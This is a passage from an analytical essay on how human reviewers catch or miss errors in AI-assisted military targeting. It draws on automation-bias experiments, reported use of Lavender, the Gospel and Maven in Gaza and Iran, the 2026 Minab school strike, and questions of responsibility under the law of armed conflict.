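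In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the others rejected 20.0 percent. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. The experiment did not test the money and the feedback separately, so it is unclear which made the difference.

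Putting these rates into the break-even formula gives a rough idea of when such people would improve on a machine's answers.

| Reviewers | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Break-even machine error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 60% | 4% | 6% |
| First experiment | 20.2% | 7.3% | 27% |
| Third experiment, no incentives or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 38% |
| Third experiment, with incentives and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 16% |

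Even with incentives and feedback, the participants would make a system worse unless it was wrong at least 16 percent of the time. The true threshold is somewhat higher, because the calculation treats every rejection of a wrong answer as a correction. Trained analysts working in their own field should do better than members of the public answering trick questions.

The two studies also differed in when people saw the advice. The cadets had to commit to an answer first, while Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the chatbot before thinking about the question, and probably did so most when they were unsure. Reviewers may therefore catch more errors if they record their own judgement before seeing the machine's, but neither study tested this directly.

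Advice from a machine can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) used a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that people said "I don't know" 44 percent of the time without AI and 3 percent with it, while their accuracy fell from 27 to 9 percent. Paying people for accuracy raised the figures with AI only to 8 and 16 percent, respectively. This suggests that officers may be less willing to hold fire in an unfamiliar situation once software has given them an answer.

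### When people and machines do worse together

A larger body of research compares people working with AI to people or AI working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, using standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring systems. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

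In more than 95 percent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is how human approval works in most military systems. When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations.

One experiment in the analysis used the same set-up for different tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds.

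| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks. People raised accuracy to 90 percent on the birds, so they must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's errors there, but on the hotel reviews they changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, human approval helps least on tasks that software does better than staff, which are the tasks for which armed forces most want to use AI.

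The average loss may depend on which studies are included. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023. The baseline also exaggerates the loss a little, because the researchers used the same results to decide which of the two was better, and chance affects which one scores higher.

However, *AutoAnalysis*, a later analysis of generative AI by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), found a similar pattern in almost entirely different studies. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. Only 171 of the results included the AI working alone, so the second figure is much less certain. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at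 each stage.

People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. This finding is exploratory, since the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. But it makes sense for targeting, where an officer could add to the software's work rather than repeating it. For example, the software could search imagery for vehicles while the officer uses other intelligence to judge whether the house beside one is occupied.

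### Patriot, Vincennes and the Soviet alarm of 1983

The Patriot air defence system shows what can happen when reviewers trust a machine too much. Its batteries shot down two coalition aircraft in Iraq in 2003. One was a British Tornado, which the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew had formal authority to hold fire, but according to the British inquiry, they had about a minute to decide. They had few ways to find out that the machine was wrong, and their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

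In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard, after its crew misread data that the ship's equipment had recorded correctly. *What is Human in Judgment?* calls this algorithm aversion, stating that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports a weaker claim. The system's recordings showed that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian transponder code, but crew members reported that it was descending and transmitting a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

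Aegis had data consistent with an airliner but did not identify the aircraft as one. The crew had to work that out while their ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. Investigators concluded that the equipment had worked as designed, and that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably distorted how the crew read the data. They also recommended making altitude easier to see on the ship's large displays. Correct data is a weak safeguard if people under pressure can easily misread it.

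The best-known correct override took place on 26 September 1983, when the Soviet Union's new satellite warning system reported the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said he had doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles and had not fully trusted the new system. Ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, detected nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches.

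Petrov had a single alarm to assess, technical knowledge of the system, a reason for doubt that did not come from its display, and another sensor that could soon show whether the alarm was real. His job was also to evaluate the warning, not just pass it on. Even so, he later said he had been far from certain. One correct override does not show how often officers in his position would be right, and people remember this case partly because it ended well.

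### What a real review requires

Reviewers can catch an error only if they have information that the error has not affected. Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and 30 of them come from an outdated map that the reviewers also use. If the reviewers miss those 30 and catch 60 percent of the other 20, they catch 12 of the 50 errors, or 24 percent. If they also overturn 4 percent of the correct outputs, the final error rate is 7.6 percent, compared with 5 percent without review. The strike on the school in Minab was probably a shared error, like those from the map. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) cites research that traces the advantage of human-AI teams to differences in what the two know and can do. A second sensor or a recent report from someone on the ground can therefore be more useful than a second reviewer looking at the same screen.

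If five reviewers each work eight hours and the AI system sends them 3,000 cases a day, they have 48 seconds per case. Suppose that at this speed they catch 10 percent of the errors and overturn 1 percent of the correct outputs. If the system is wrong 5 percent of the time, they correct 15 of its 150 errors and introduce about 29 new ones, leaving 164. If they instead spend ten minutes on each case, they can review only 240. Suppose the system's confidence scores help them choose 240 cases that include 50 of the errors. If they catch 60 percent of those errors and overturn 4 percent of the correct outputs they review, about 128 errors remain across all 3,000 cases.

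Reviewing fewer cases thoroughly can therefore work better than glancing at all of them. The armed force must then accept that it is delegating the other 2,760 cases to the software. If reviewers only glanced at those cases, the software would still decide most of them in practice. Critics have raised this concern about reported review times in Gaza.

Reviewers also need enough skill to do the task without the machine, and relying on the machine can weaken that skill. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study that linked doctors' repeated use of AI during colonoscopies to worse detection when the doctors worked without it. Regular practice without the software would show whether reviewers are losing their skill and might help them keep it.

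Personality probably matters too. People in the Wharton experiments who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to. According to Wharton Executive Education's (2026) summary of the research, the risk is greatest when the people keenest to use AI are also the least likely to question it. An armed force that picks volunteers to work with a new system may end up with these people as its reviewers.

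Finally, reviewers have to be free to refuse. An officer who needs a colonel's signature to reject a target but can approve it with a click has a strong reason to approve, especially if his superiors would blame him for a missed launcher. Commanders can reduce this pressure by making refusal as easy as approval and by adding an option to ask for more information. They should not set a quota for refusals, though, because that would push officers to reject correct outputs.

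### Designs and training with measured effects

Combining rewards with immediate feedback produced the clearest measured improvement, roughly doubling how often Shaw and Nave's participants rejected wrong answers. Combat seldom provides immediate feedback, but exercises can if instructors know the right answers. The experiment measured the improvement only while participants were receiving feedback, so whether it would last into later operations is unknown.

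The evidence on explanations is mixed. The 2024 analysis found that neither explanations nor confidence levels significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. The 2026 analysis found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations, but this result compared them with people working alone, not with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to question the output and check it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. On a targeting screen, a button that opens the original sensor data might therefore help more than a paragraph explaining why the software chose the target.

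Telling users how thoroughly a system has been tested can also change their behaviour. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the public responded almost equally to both descriptions. The cadets' response is sensible if the description is true, but in the experiment the researchers set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the description gave no information about whether the advice was right. Cadets who trusted test results would respond just as strongly to a supplier's exaggerated claim.

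An armed force can test how well its reviewers catch errors by planting both wrong and correct outputs in their normal queue. Planting only errors would reward a reviewer who rejected everything. The test has to be fairly large. If reviewers caught 30 of 50 planted errors and overturned 20 of 500 correct outputs, the best estimates would be 60 and 4 percent, as in the worked example, but the 95 percent ranges would be about 45 to 74 percent and 2.5 to 6 percent. If the system is wrong 5 percent of the time, the error rate after review could then be anywhere from under 4 percent to over 8, so the test would not show whether review helps. Planting a few thousand correct outputs would narrow that range considerably.

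Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert. In a 2016 review, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The share of errors that reviewers catch may therefore fall as the software improves, just when the formula requires it to rise. After a major update, an armed force should retest its reviewers as well as the software. If they spoil more outputs than they correct, it could limit them to vetoing the most harmful actions, or to cases where they have information the software lacks.

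## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran have both used AI decision-support software to choose very large numbers of targets. Neither military has published error rates. Most public knowledge of how the software performed comes from anonymous officers and officials, so some claims about it are much better supported than others.

### Lavender and the Gospel

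The Israeli military uses a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings and other structures to attack. It has acknowledged using the system, and in November 2023 its website described it as a way to produce targets quickly. Earlier that year, Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the military used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that a machine it used in the 2021 war produced 100 in a day, and the military attacked half of them. These figures do not show how many of the targets were correct.

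Lavender reportedly marks people instead of buildings. The main account is an April 2024 article by Yuval Abraham for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and found about 90 percent of them correct. The military then approved widespread use of the list. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

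The reported 10 percent error rate is the share of marked people who were not militants. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. That would be a false-alarm rate below one in 500 among Gaza's roughly 2.2 million inhabitants.

The 10 percent is also uncertain. If staff checked 300 names, the true rate could plausibly have been from 7 to 14 percent, or about 2,600 to 5,200 people. A bigger problem is that the check applied to only one version of the list. Abraham's sources said the number of names depended on where the military set the cut-off, and a broader definition of a militant brought in police and civil defence workers. Suppose a list has 27,000 names, 10 percent of them wrong, and commanders then lower the cut-off to add 10,000 more, half of them wrong. The error rate for the full list rises to 21 percent, although the software has not changed and the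 earlier check was accurate.

Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours of work. Confirming that a person is a man would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not two errors the officers described, in which a man shared a militant's name or used a phone that had once belonged to one. If their account is right, this was delegation in effect, because the software determined who counted as a militant.

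### The Israeli denial and the commanders' thresholds

The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. In a statement to the *Guardian*, it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

The last part of the denial and the officers' account could both be true, since a military can have such a rule and not follow it. But the first part cannot be true if the system scores people by how likely they are to be militants. Nobody outside the military can determine whether it does without seeing the system's records.

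Later reporting focused more on the limits that commanders chose. The *New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an order on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, far more than usual. The military then used up much of its pre-war target list within days and turned to an unproven AI-assisted method to find more. The *Washington Post* reported the same month that the military had cut the human intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one.

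These choices could easily matter more than the software's accuracy. Suppose 100 strikes each kill their target and five bystanders, and ten of the targets are not militants. The strikes kill 510 people who are not militants. Software that made no mistakes would prevent the ten mistaken strikes and save 60 of those people. Keeping the faulty software but limiting each strike to one bystander death would save 400.

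However, a permissive rule does more harm when it applies to more targets, and the software reportedly supplied thousands. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) similarly expects AI to multiply the mistakes caused by confirmation bias, the tendency to read ambiguous facts as support for what one already believes. The reports on Gaza therefore don't support putting all the blame on either the software or the commanders, and they contain too little data to divide it between them.

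### The strike on the school in Minab

The American strike of 28 February 2026 on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, is easier to reconstruct. The building was once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a reprint from the *New York Times*, reports that the building was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images show that the watchtowers disappeared and that the building gained three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. Just Security reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets for the US military, nevertheless kept labelling the building a military target.

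In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, describes that database as a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the record.

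Accounts differ on what the analyst wrote. A US official told AP (2026) that the analyst had identified the building as a school, while The Decoder mentions only changes at the site. Identifying the building as a school should have been enough to take it off the list, whereas a note about new walls might have prompted another look.

The targeting staff also used old images. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, says the images were seven years old and did not show the school. But it also describes a commercial image from 2018 that shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings, which an image from 2019 should have shown too. Either the military's images were older than reported, or they were less clear, or somebody looked at the school and did not recognise it. In the last case, a newer image might not have helped.

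In late February, negotiations with Iran collapsed and the administration ordered a very large opening attack. Planners had a matter of days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets, according to The New Indian Express. The school entered Maven with its old label and was among the targets the system recommended for the first day. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed it, and confidence in the label stayed high throughout. After staff cuts, no civilian-harm specialist looked at it. It is unclear whether anyone used target vetting, an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target.

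The first bombs fell on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. on the 28th, a school day. AP found that the teachers in Minab then began calling parents to collect their children. Missiles hit the school at around 10:45, according to a provincial governor cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Amnesty International (2026) found that the attack also hit 12 structures in the neighbouring IRGC compound.

Public evidence supports part of this sequence of events. Satellite images show the building's conversion, and weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American missile that Iran does not have. The accounts of the 2019 note, the reviewers' confidence and Maven's role come from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters.

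### How many people died

Counts of the dead at the Minab school vary by about 20. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the local prosecutor's breakdown, which includes 26 teachers, seven parents and a teacher's unborn child. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, identified the victims by name from public sources, so its count is the easiest to check.

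| Source | Killed | Children |
|---|---|---|
| The Philadelphia Inquirer, March | At least 175 | "Scores" |
| Amnesty International, March | 168 | Over 100 |
| Minab prosecutor, April (from DeCamp) | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars | 157 named, possibly up to 168 | 123 |

Iranian state media also settled on 168, the number the government used in its messaging. Independent counting was difficult because Iran shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out. The remaining disagreement over the number does not affect any conclusion about how the strike happened.

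### Explanations for the error

Three weeks after the strike, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told the news site Semafor that humans were to blame. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports their view that the base was a deliberate target, one that analysts had selected in advance, probably from a list compiled over decades. Analysts either missed the school or failed to record it. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software could have compared satellite images or searched the internet. Officials also told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that Claude did not directly create targets. The Decoder, however, reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

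Bloomberg's later account draws on more than two dozen current and former officials, including some involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. They listed over-reliance on AI as one of several causes, along with flawed intelligence, old images, haste and the loss of staff who worked on civilian harm. The officials could not say why some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

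Palantir told Bloomberg that the quality of the data and the job of spotting flaws in the intelligence were not its responsibility. The company also said that nothing pointed to a failure of its software. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data. But they added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

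The three accounts are mostly about different things. Semafor's sources explain how the wrong label got into the database, and Bloomberg's explain why nobody caught it afterwards. Palantir's statement is about what it had agreed to supply, and it could be accurate even if the staff relied on Maven for more than that. The disagreement is over whether the strike would have happened without the software, and nobody has published evidence that would settle it. If the staff would have checked the records themselves without Maven, then Maven contributed to the error even though it didn't malfunction. If they would have trusted the label anyway, Maven contributed only by helping them process more targets in the time available.

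All of these sources also have an interest in the answer. An officer who approved the target might prefer to blame the software, a supplier would rather blame the data, and supporters of military AI have reason to favour Semafor's version. The full inquiry could settle some of this, since investigators interviewed those involved, but the Pentagon has not released it. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that the inquiry had been nearly finished for months, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report until at least after the elections of 3 November. By 22 November the Pentagon had still not said what caused the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by *The Atlantic*.

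A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completing it. In October the Pentagon said the investigation was still ongoing, so the bill's 30-day period would not have begun.

### A check that nobody had assigned

If Bloomberg's account is right, the staff relied on Maven to check whether intelligence was current, a task its supplier said it had never taken on. Nobody seems to have authorized the system to do this, and there is no public sign that anybody had tested whether it could. This would be an automation-bias error of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system doesn't alert them to it, but Maven may not have been able to give such an alert.

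The absence of a warning is useful evidence that a target record is current only if the system would probably have flagged an outdated one. Suppose 20 of 1,000 target records are out of date. A checker that catches 80 percent of them flags 16 and misses four. A system that does not check misses all 20. An officer looking at an unflagged target sees the same screen in both cases, but the record is about five times as likely to be out of date if the system did not check it.

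Air Force Times mentions Maven's reported 60 percent accuracy alongside the strike on the school, but the staff could not have used that figure to tell which situation they were in. A system could recognise every object in an image and still not detect that a building's label in a database was ten years old.

Testing for the missing ability would have been fairly simple. An armed force could collect old records of sites that have since become schools, clinics or flats, mix them with accurate records, and count how many the system flags. By the rule of three, the system would have to flag 60 out of 60 such records to show that it misses fewer than about 5 percent. A system without this ability would fail on the first few. The force could also list every check a target needs and the person or system responsible for each, so that it could spot any unassigned check before the war.

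Palantir has since added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the tools had already found some anomalies. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, though not that it would have flagged the school. The number of anomalies found also doesn't show how well the tools work unless we know how many they missed and how many false alarms they raised. If the tools flag a third of all targets, hurried staff will probably learn to dismiss the flags.

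The new tools may also make the original problem worse. Staff who trusted Maven to check intelligence when that was not its function now have more reason to do so. If the tools compare military databases only with each other, they will still miss a building that is listed incorrectly in every database.

### Which check would have stopped the strike

Another review of the same file would probably not have helped much, because several people had already looked at the target and all had started from the same label. The no-strike list, which names protected sites such as schools and hospitals, did not help either. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian-protection office, told AP that people there knew it was out of date.

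The most obvious remedy is to connect the 2019 note to the target database, which would have worked if the note said that the building was a school. But this remedy relies on an analyst having happened to notice the site, so it would not help with sites that no analyst had looked at.

Comparing old and new satellite images would cover more sites. According to Albergotti's sources, reviewers normally check targets in the last day or two before a strike and send any anomalies for comparison by computer vision. Under this procedure, the software would have looked for changes in Minab only if a person had first suspected one. Running the comparison on every target would fix this, but it would also produce many irrelevant alerts, since most military bases gain a wall or a car park over ten years.

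Searching public sources is probably the best single way to catch a mislabeled target. Albergotti notes that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. The search does not rely on the military's label, and analysts can run it without first suspecting an error. At ten minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, or about one working day for a team of 20. Some targeting experts want to automate the comparison of targets with services such as Google Maps and have people review the anomalies.

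An enemy that knew of this check could register a false school inside a missile base. A person should therefore review any match using recent images, instead of the system removing the target automatically. The check will also miss some real schools because they aren't on public maps. But it takes so little effort compared with the harm of a mistaken strike that it would be worthwhile even if it seldom found anything.

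The United States could also have delayed striking the building, which could not move like a mobile launcher, and it had chosen when to start the war. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding to an attack without time to plan. Planners wanted to hit many sites at once to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, but leaving one doubtful building off a list of 1,000 would hardly have reduced the surprise.

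### Whether slower targeting was safer

War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. This overstates the haste behind the Minab strike, because the reviews took place before the war began and several people could work at once. If 20 teams had each worked 12 hours a day for three days, they could have spent about 43 minutes on each of 1,000 targets. The actual time per target is not public. The 86-second figure is more relevant to targets that appear during the fighting.

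Striking targets faster increases the number of errors even if the error rate stays the same. The Pentagon counted 13,000 targets struck in the first weeks, according to 72news.ru. If one target in 1,000 was mislabeled as badly as the school was, there would have been 13 such strikes. An old database does much less harm when a staff can work through only a few dozen targets a week.

However, people have made the same kind of mistake when choosing targets more slowly, without AI. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of central intelligence, told Congress that analysts had the wrong location for the intended target, and that the databases meant to catch such errors still listed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer tried to raise doubts about the target, but the strike went ahead. The case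 closely resembles Minab. The Decoder reports that some American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old.

More time does not help much if people spend it confirming what they already believe. Crootof attributes two later strikes in Afghanistan partly to confirmation bias. A 2015 strike hit a medical facility and killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. American drones had followed the targeted driver for about eight hours before the Kabul strike. Crootof also cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan.

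None of this shows that the AI-assisted process was as safe as the older one. The Afghan figure is a share of harmful incidents, so it does not measure how often strikes went wrong. The Iranian campaign has no published error rate either. Minab became known because the building was full of children, and a similar mistake about an empty warehouse might never have become public.

The Pentagon could make the comparison itself by drawing a random sample of several hundred targets from the Iranian list and another from a campaign before Maven, then having analysts establish what each building was on the day of the strike. The analysts would need sources outside the target database and should not know which buildings had already drawn complaints. The audit would show whether the share of targets with outdated labels had risen. To find out whether reviewers had become worse at catching these errors,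 the analysts would also have to sample the targets reviewers rejected.

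## Who answers for a delegated decision

Being accountable for a delegated decision that goes wrong can mean having to explain it, take the blame for it, face legal liability or correct whatever caused the error. Each of these may fall to a different person, or to nobody.

After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the US Navy published an explanation and recommended a correction to the ship's displays, but disciplined nobody. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

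### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines can do harm for which nobody deserves blame. His argument has five steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible if it works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.
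3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it runs, so neither of them can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. Nobody therefore has enough control over some of its errors to be responsible for them.
5. Society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

Society must then either blame people unfairly or find a new way to deal with the gap in responsibility. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the lift improves over time, but could not have foreseen this delay.

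Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets, and concludes that using them is wrong:

1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes. Killing people without this treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed the risk of error, or if the machine made choices they could not predict.
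3. The commander is not responsible, because the orders did not determine which target the machine chose.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
5. Nobody can therefore fairly answer for these deaths.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are not fully under their commanders' control but are too young to be held responsible. He was writing about future machines with something like goals of their own. He accepted that the weapons of 2007 were more like artillery, where the commander answers for shells that land off target. But he thought a version of the problem arises even when a person makes the final decision but relies on AI to do so. His example is a fighter pilot whose display labels other aircraft as friend or foe. If a label is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot who fires is to blame.

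### Responsibility for choosing to rely on a system

The main reply is that commanders, buyers and designers remain responsible for the choice to rely on the machine. In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman argues that our existing moral understanding of war is enough to assign blame for wrongful killings by autonomous weapons. An officer who fields a detector with a false-alarm rate of 3 percent knows that it will mistake about 30 of every 1,000 harmless vehicles for launchers, though not which ones.

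Matthias anticipates this reply and objects that a statistic about average performance does not guarantee that a particular error won't happen. That is true, but people often answer for risks they know only as statistics. If a company sells cars knowing that the brakes will fail in one of every 10,000, it is to blame for the crashes even though it could not have predicted which cars would crash.

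Most decision-support systems are also more predictable than Matthias's lift. Engineers usually leave a model unchanged between updates, so testers can measure how often it fails and in which cases. If an armed force lets a model keep learning during operations, or replaces it every month without new tests, it creates much of the gap itself and is responsible for doing so.

Some errors will be no one's fault. A family may still die even if the buyer tested the system properly, the commander kept within its operating limits and the analyst checked the target. This can also happen when people decide without software. Sparrow accepts that war involves accidents and objects only to weapons for which it is typically impossible to find anyone responsible. With decision-support systems, such cases need not be typical if an armed force measures the errors and someone knowingly accepts them.

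### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied how people explained several well-known accidents involving automated systems, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and found that they tended to blame an operator who had only limited control. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organization for ethnographers who work in industry, defines a moral crumple zone as one that protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest operator.

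The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003 had little time or training to catch the system's error. It would have been easy to blame them because they fired the missile, but punishing them would have left the next crew with the same software and training.

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) describes an incentive for operators to defer to AI. An operator who overrides the software may take the blame if this turns out badly, while one who follows a bad recommendation can blame the AI. But an operator who approves a target because he expects to be able to blame the software may still be held responsible by his superiors after a public disaster, because he signed the approval.

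The idea of a crumple zone can excuse too much, though. A reviewer who had ten minutes, the original images and an easy way to refuse, but approved the target without looking, deserves blame. Investigators could gauge how much by giving the same case to 20 similar reviewers under the same conditions, which aviation safety specialists call a substitution test. The fault is mostly in the conditions if 18 of them also approve the target, but the original reviewer has much more to answer for if only two do.

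### What the law of armed conflict requires

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must also take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) says the verification rule is likely part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

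"Feasible" means practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Suppose an extra check on a list of 500 targets takes ten minutes per target, or about 83 hours of staff time, and would prevent two mistaken strikes. A headquarters planning an attack weeks ahead could hardly call the check infeasible, but a unit under fire might.

Wolf divides verification into stages. Someone decides which kinds of people or objects are lawful targets, chooses a method for sorting targets from non-targets, and chooses the features to sort by. People or software then do the sorting, and may also have to identify and locate each target. An error at any stage can kill civilians, so Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage. He gives the example of planners who carefully establish that a factory is a lawful target, then order pilots to bomb from so high up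 that they cannot tell it from nearby civilian factories.

This means that the final reviewer cannot carry out the whole duty. In the officers' accounts from Gaza, for example, a reviewer who only confirmed that a name belonged to a man could not have corrected an overly broad definition of a militant. (Wolf uses these accounts as an illustration and does not assume that they are accurate.)

In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) use the reported Israeli systems to argue that decision-support software increasingly helps to identify, select and nominate targets. This can limit or even exclude human involvement in legally significant decisions, so they challenge the view that such software is harmless because it only assists people. If they are right, an armed force that concentrates its legal checks on the final approval starts those checks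 too late.

The International Committee of the Red Cross does not oppose using software to inform these decisions. Its *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* accepts that such systems may help commanders assess all the available information, as the law requires. But it holds that humans must make the legal determinations, and that relying solely on one system's output is unlikely to be enough to establish that a target is lawful. Users need time to deliberate, a second source that is independent of the first, and a real ability to disregard the output.

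### What a commander should have known

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can be criminally liable for crimes committed by forces under their command. The statute of the International Criminal Court applies this to military commanders who knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. However, software is not a subordinate that can commit a crime, and an honest mistake about a target is generally not a war crime, because crimes such as attacking civilians require more than carelessness. A state can therefore breach its duty to verify targets without anyone being guilty of a crime.

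The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so relying on an AI system's recommendation affects whether a commander acted reasonably. If the system has a good record on similar targets in similar conditions, its recommendation supports a reasonable belief that the target is lawful. But a commander who has received a test report describing a weakness in the system can't claim that nobody could have known about it.

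Avoiding such reports is not much of a defence either. Wolf quotes the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which said a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate information about potential targets. A system is hard to call effective if nobody has tested its main source of recommendations.

Amoroso and colleagues go further, arguing that by using software with a reported error rate of about 10 percent, Israel accepted the "virtual certainty" of attacking unlawful targets and so broke the rules on distinction and proportionality. This argument is too broad, because it would make every large campaign unlawful. Even if a staff used no software and was wrong about only 1 percent of targets, 1,000 strikes would almost certainly include a mistake. The error rate is better evidence about what verification was feasible. A commander who knows that one name in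 ten is wrong has a strong reason to look for a check that would catch the errors. If reviewers did spend about 20 seconds per name, it is hard to believe that no further checking was feasible.

### One wrong recommendation

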